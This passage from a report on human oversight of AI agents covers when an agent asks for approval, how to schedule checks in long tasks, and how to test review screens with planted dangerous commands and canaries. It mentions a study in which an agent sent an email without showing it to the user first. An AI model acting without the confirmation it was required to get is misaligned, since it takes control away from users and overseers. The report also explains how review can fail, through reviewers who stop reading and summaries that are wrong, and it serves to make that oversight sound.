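| No | Yes or no | Small | Runs the action and records it |
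| No | Yes | Large | Asks |
| No | No | Large | Investigates, then asks and lists what is still unknown |

An action with unknown effects belongs in the first row only if it runs entirely inside a staging area, with no network access. The harness should block anything the user has forbidden, without asking for approval. For the last row, the harness might run a script on a copy of the files or query the database. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also suggests sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, instead of silently blocking them.

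Some people seem to want to approve certain actions but not others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants who wanted no interruptions during a file search still wanted to confirm an email before the agent sent it. Nearly all were unhappy that the agent had sent one without showing it to them first. For the file search, the study suggests a running log of the files the agent touches.

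The word "large" in the table matters because asking about every additional effect produces too many requests. Before execution, Zhang and colleagues predicted about 93% of the kinds of effect that occurred, averaged across 17 workflows. But their policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. A stricter rule would have required one in only 7, but would have missed two of the seven cases where knowing only the command was not enough to identify every effect.

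### How often to check a long task

The table covers single actions. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, even if each step is small and reversible. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step task has a 35% chance of finishing without an error.

Zhou and colleagues built a model for choosing when to pause for a check, based on a pattern they saw in their first eight participants. The participants checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, searched the steps from the beginning, corrected the first error and had the agent redo the rest.

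Suppose the user has checked everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Leaving out the time to explain the correction, which doesn't affect the best schedule, the expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + (j − m + 1) × redo + T*(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. "Confirm" is the time for one check, "diagnose" is the time to inspect one step, and "redo" is the time to repeat one. T*(j) is the shortest expected time from step j onwards. If every step succeeds with probability p, then P(no error) = pʲ⁻ⁱ and P(first error at m) = pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − p). The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the shortest expected time.

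Longer gaps between checks mean fewer confirmations but more steps to search and redo after an error. The model therefore places checks closer together when the agent is unreliable or its steps are slow to repeat.

The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did all three tasks both with the model's checks and with only a single check at the end.

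The model's checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. Many participants considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

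Every run in this comparison contained an error. In an error-free run, the extra checks only add time, so the saving would be smaller with a reliable agent. The experiment also measured time, not harm. In the model, the agent can fix a mistake by redoing the work, which is true of a badly edited image but not of a payment to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work.

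The harness could combine the two approaches by splitting a task at each action the table requires it to ask about, then using the model to schedule any checks between those points. An agent planning a trip might pause once while comparing hotels and would always pause before paying.

### How to test the screen

A test of the screen has to include legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones, or a screen that made people reject everything would get a perfect score. The basic measures are how often reviewers approve unsafe requests, how often they approve legitimate ones, and how long they take. The most useful comparison is with a plain log of the same facts, as in the consent-ledger experiment.

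Reviewers should also rate how sure they are. The Brier score measures the gap between their confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

The Brier score is the squared difference between a reviewer's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. A reviewer who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower is better. In the consent-ledger experiment, the score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the ledger. But the score also falls when people make fewer mistakes, so researchers should also report how confident people were when they approved something harmful, a measure on which the Magentic-UI display did badly.

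Harmful requests should also be about as rare in the test as they are in ordinary use, so the test has to be large. The rate of unsafe approvals was 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the ledger. By a simple calculation, a test would need about 460 decisions on harmful requests per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The ledger experiment had 120. If one request in 100 were harmful, reviewers would have to judge 46,000 requests per screen, which would take more than 400 hours at the ledger's median time per request. The number would be higher if each person judged several harmful requests, since one person's decisions tend to be alike.

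Anthropic's experiment, in which each tester saw one planted dangerous command, has a more practical design. Researchers could repeat it with different review screens, placing the dangerous command early for some testers and after 50 or more requests for others.

The test should include some incorrect effect summaries, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes. For instance, one might omit the most serious deletion, and another might give a row count that is an hour old.

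The results would show how accurate a summary has to be. Suppose a fraction a of the summaries for harmful actions is correct. The summary reduces unsafe approvals if

a × u₁ + (1 − a) × u₂ < u₀,

where u₁ is the unsafe approval rate with a correct summary, u₂ is the rate with a wrong one, and u₀ is the rate with only the exact action. In the ledger experiment, u₁ was 24.2% and u₀ was 43.3%. Nobody has measured u₂. Even if reviewers approved every harmful action that had a wrong summary, the ledger would still do better overall if at least 75% of its summaries were correct. The ledger's monitor flagged 89% of violations in its own test, but its accuracy would probably be lower with incomplete records.

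Testing can continue after the screen is in use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and giving reviewers who miss one a break or more training. Teams can also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the actions get more complex. Either could mean that reviewers have stopped reading, although they may also get faster with experience.

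This kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to judge employees. Reviewers who know they are being timed may leave a request open for a minute without reading it. A check that uses a planted error is harder to pass without reading, because the reviewer has to notice what is wrong.
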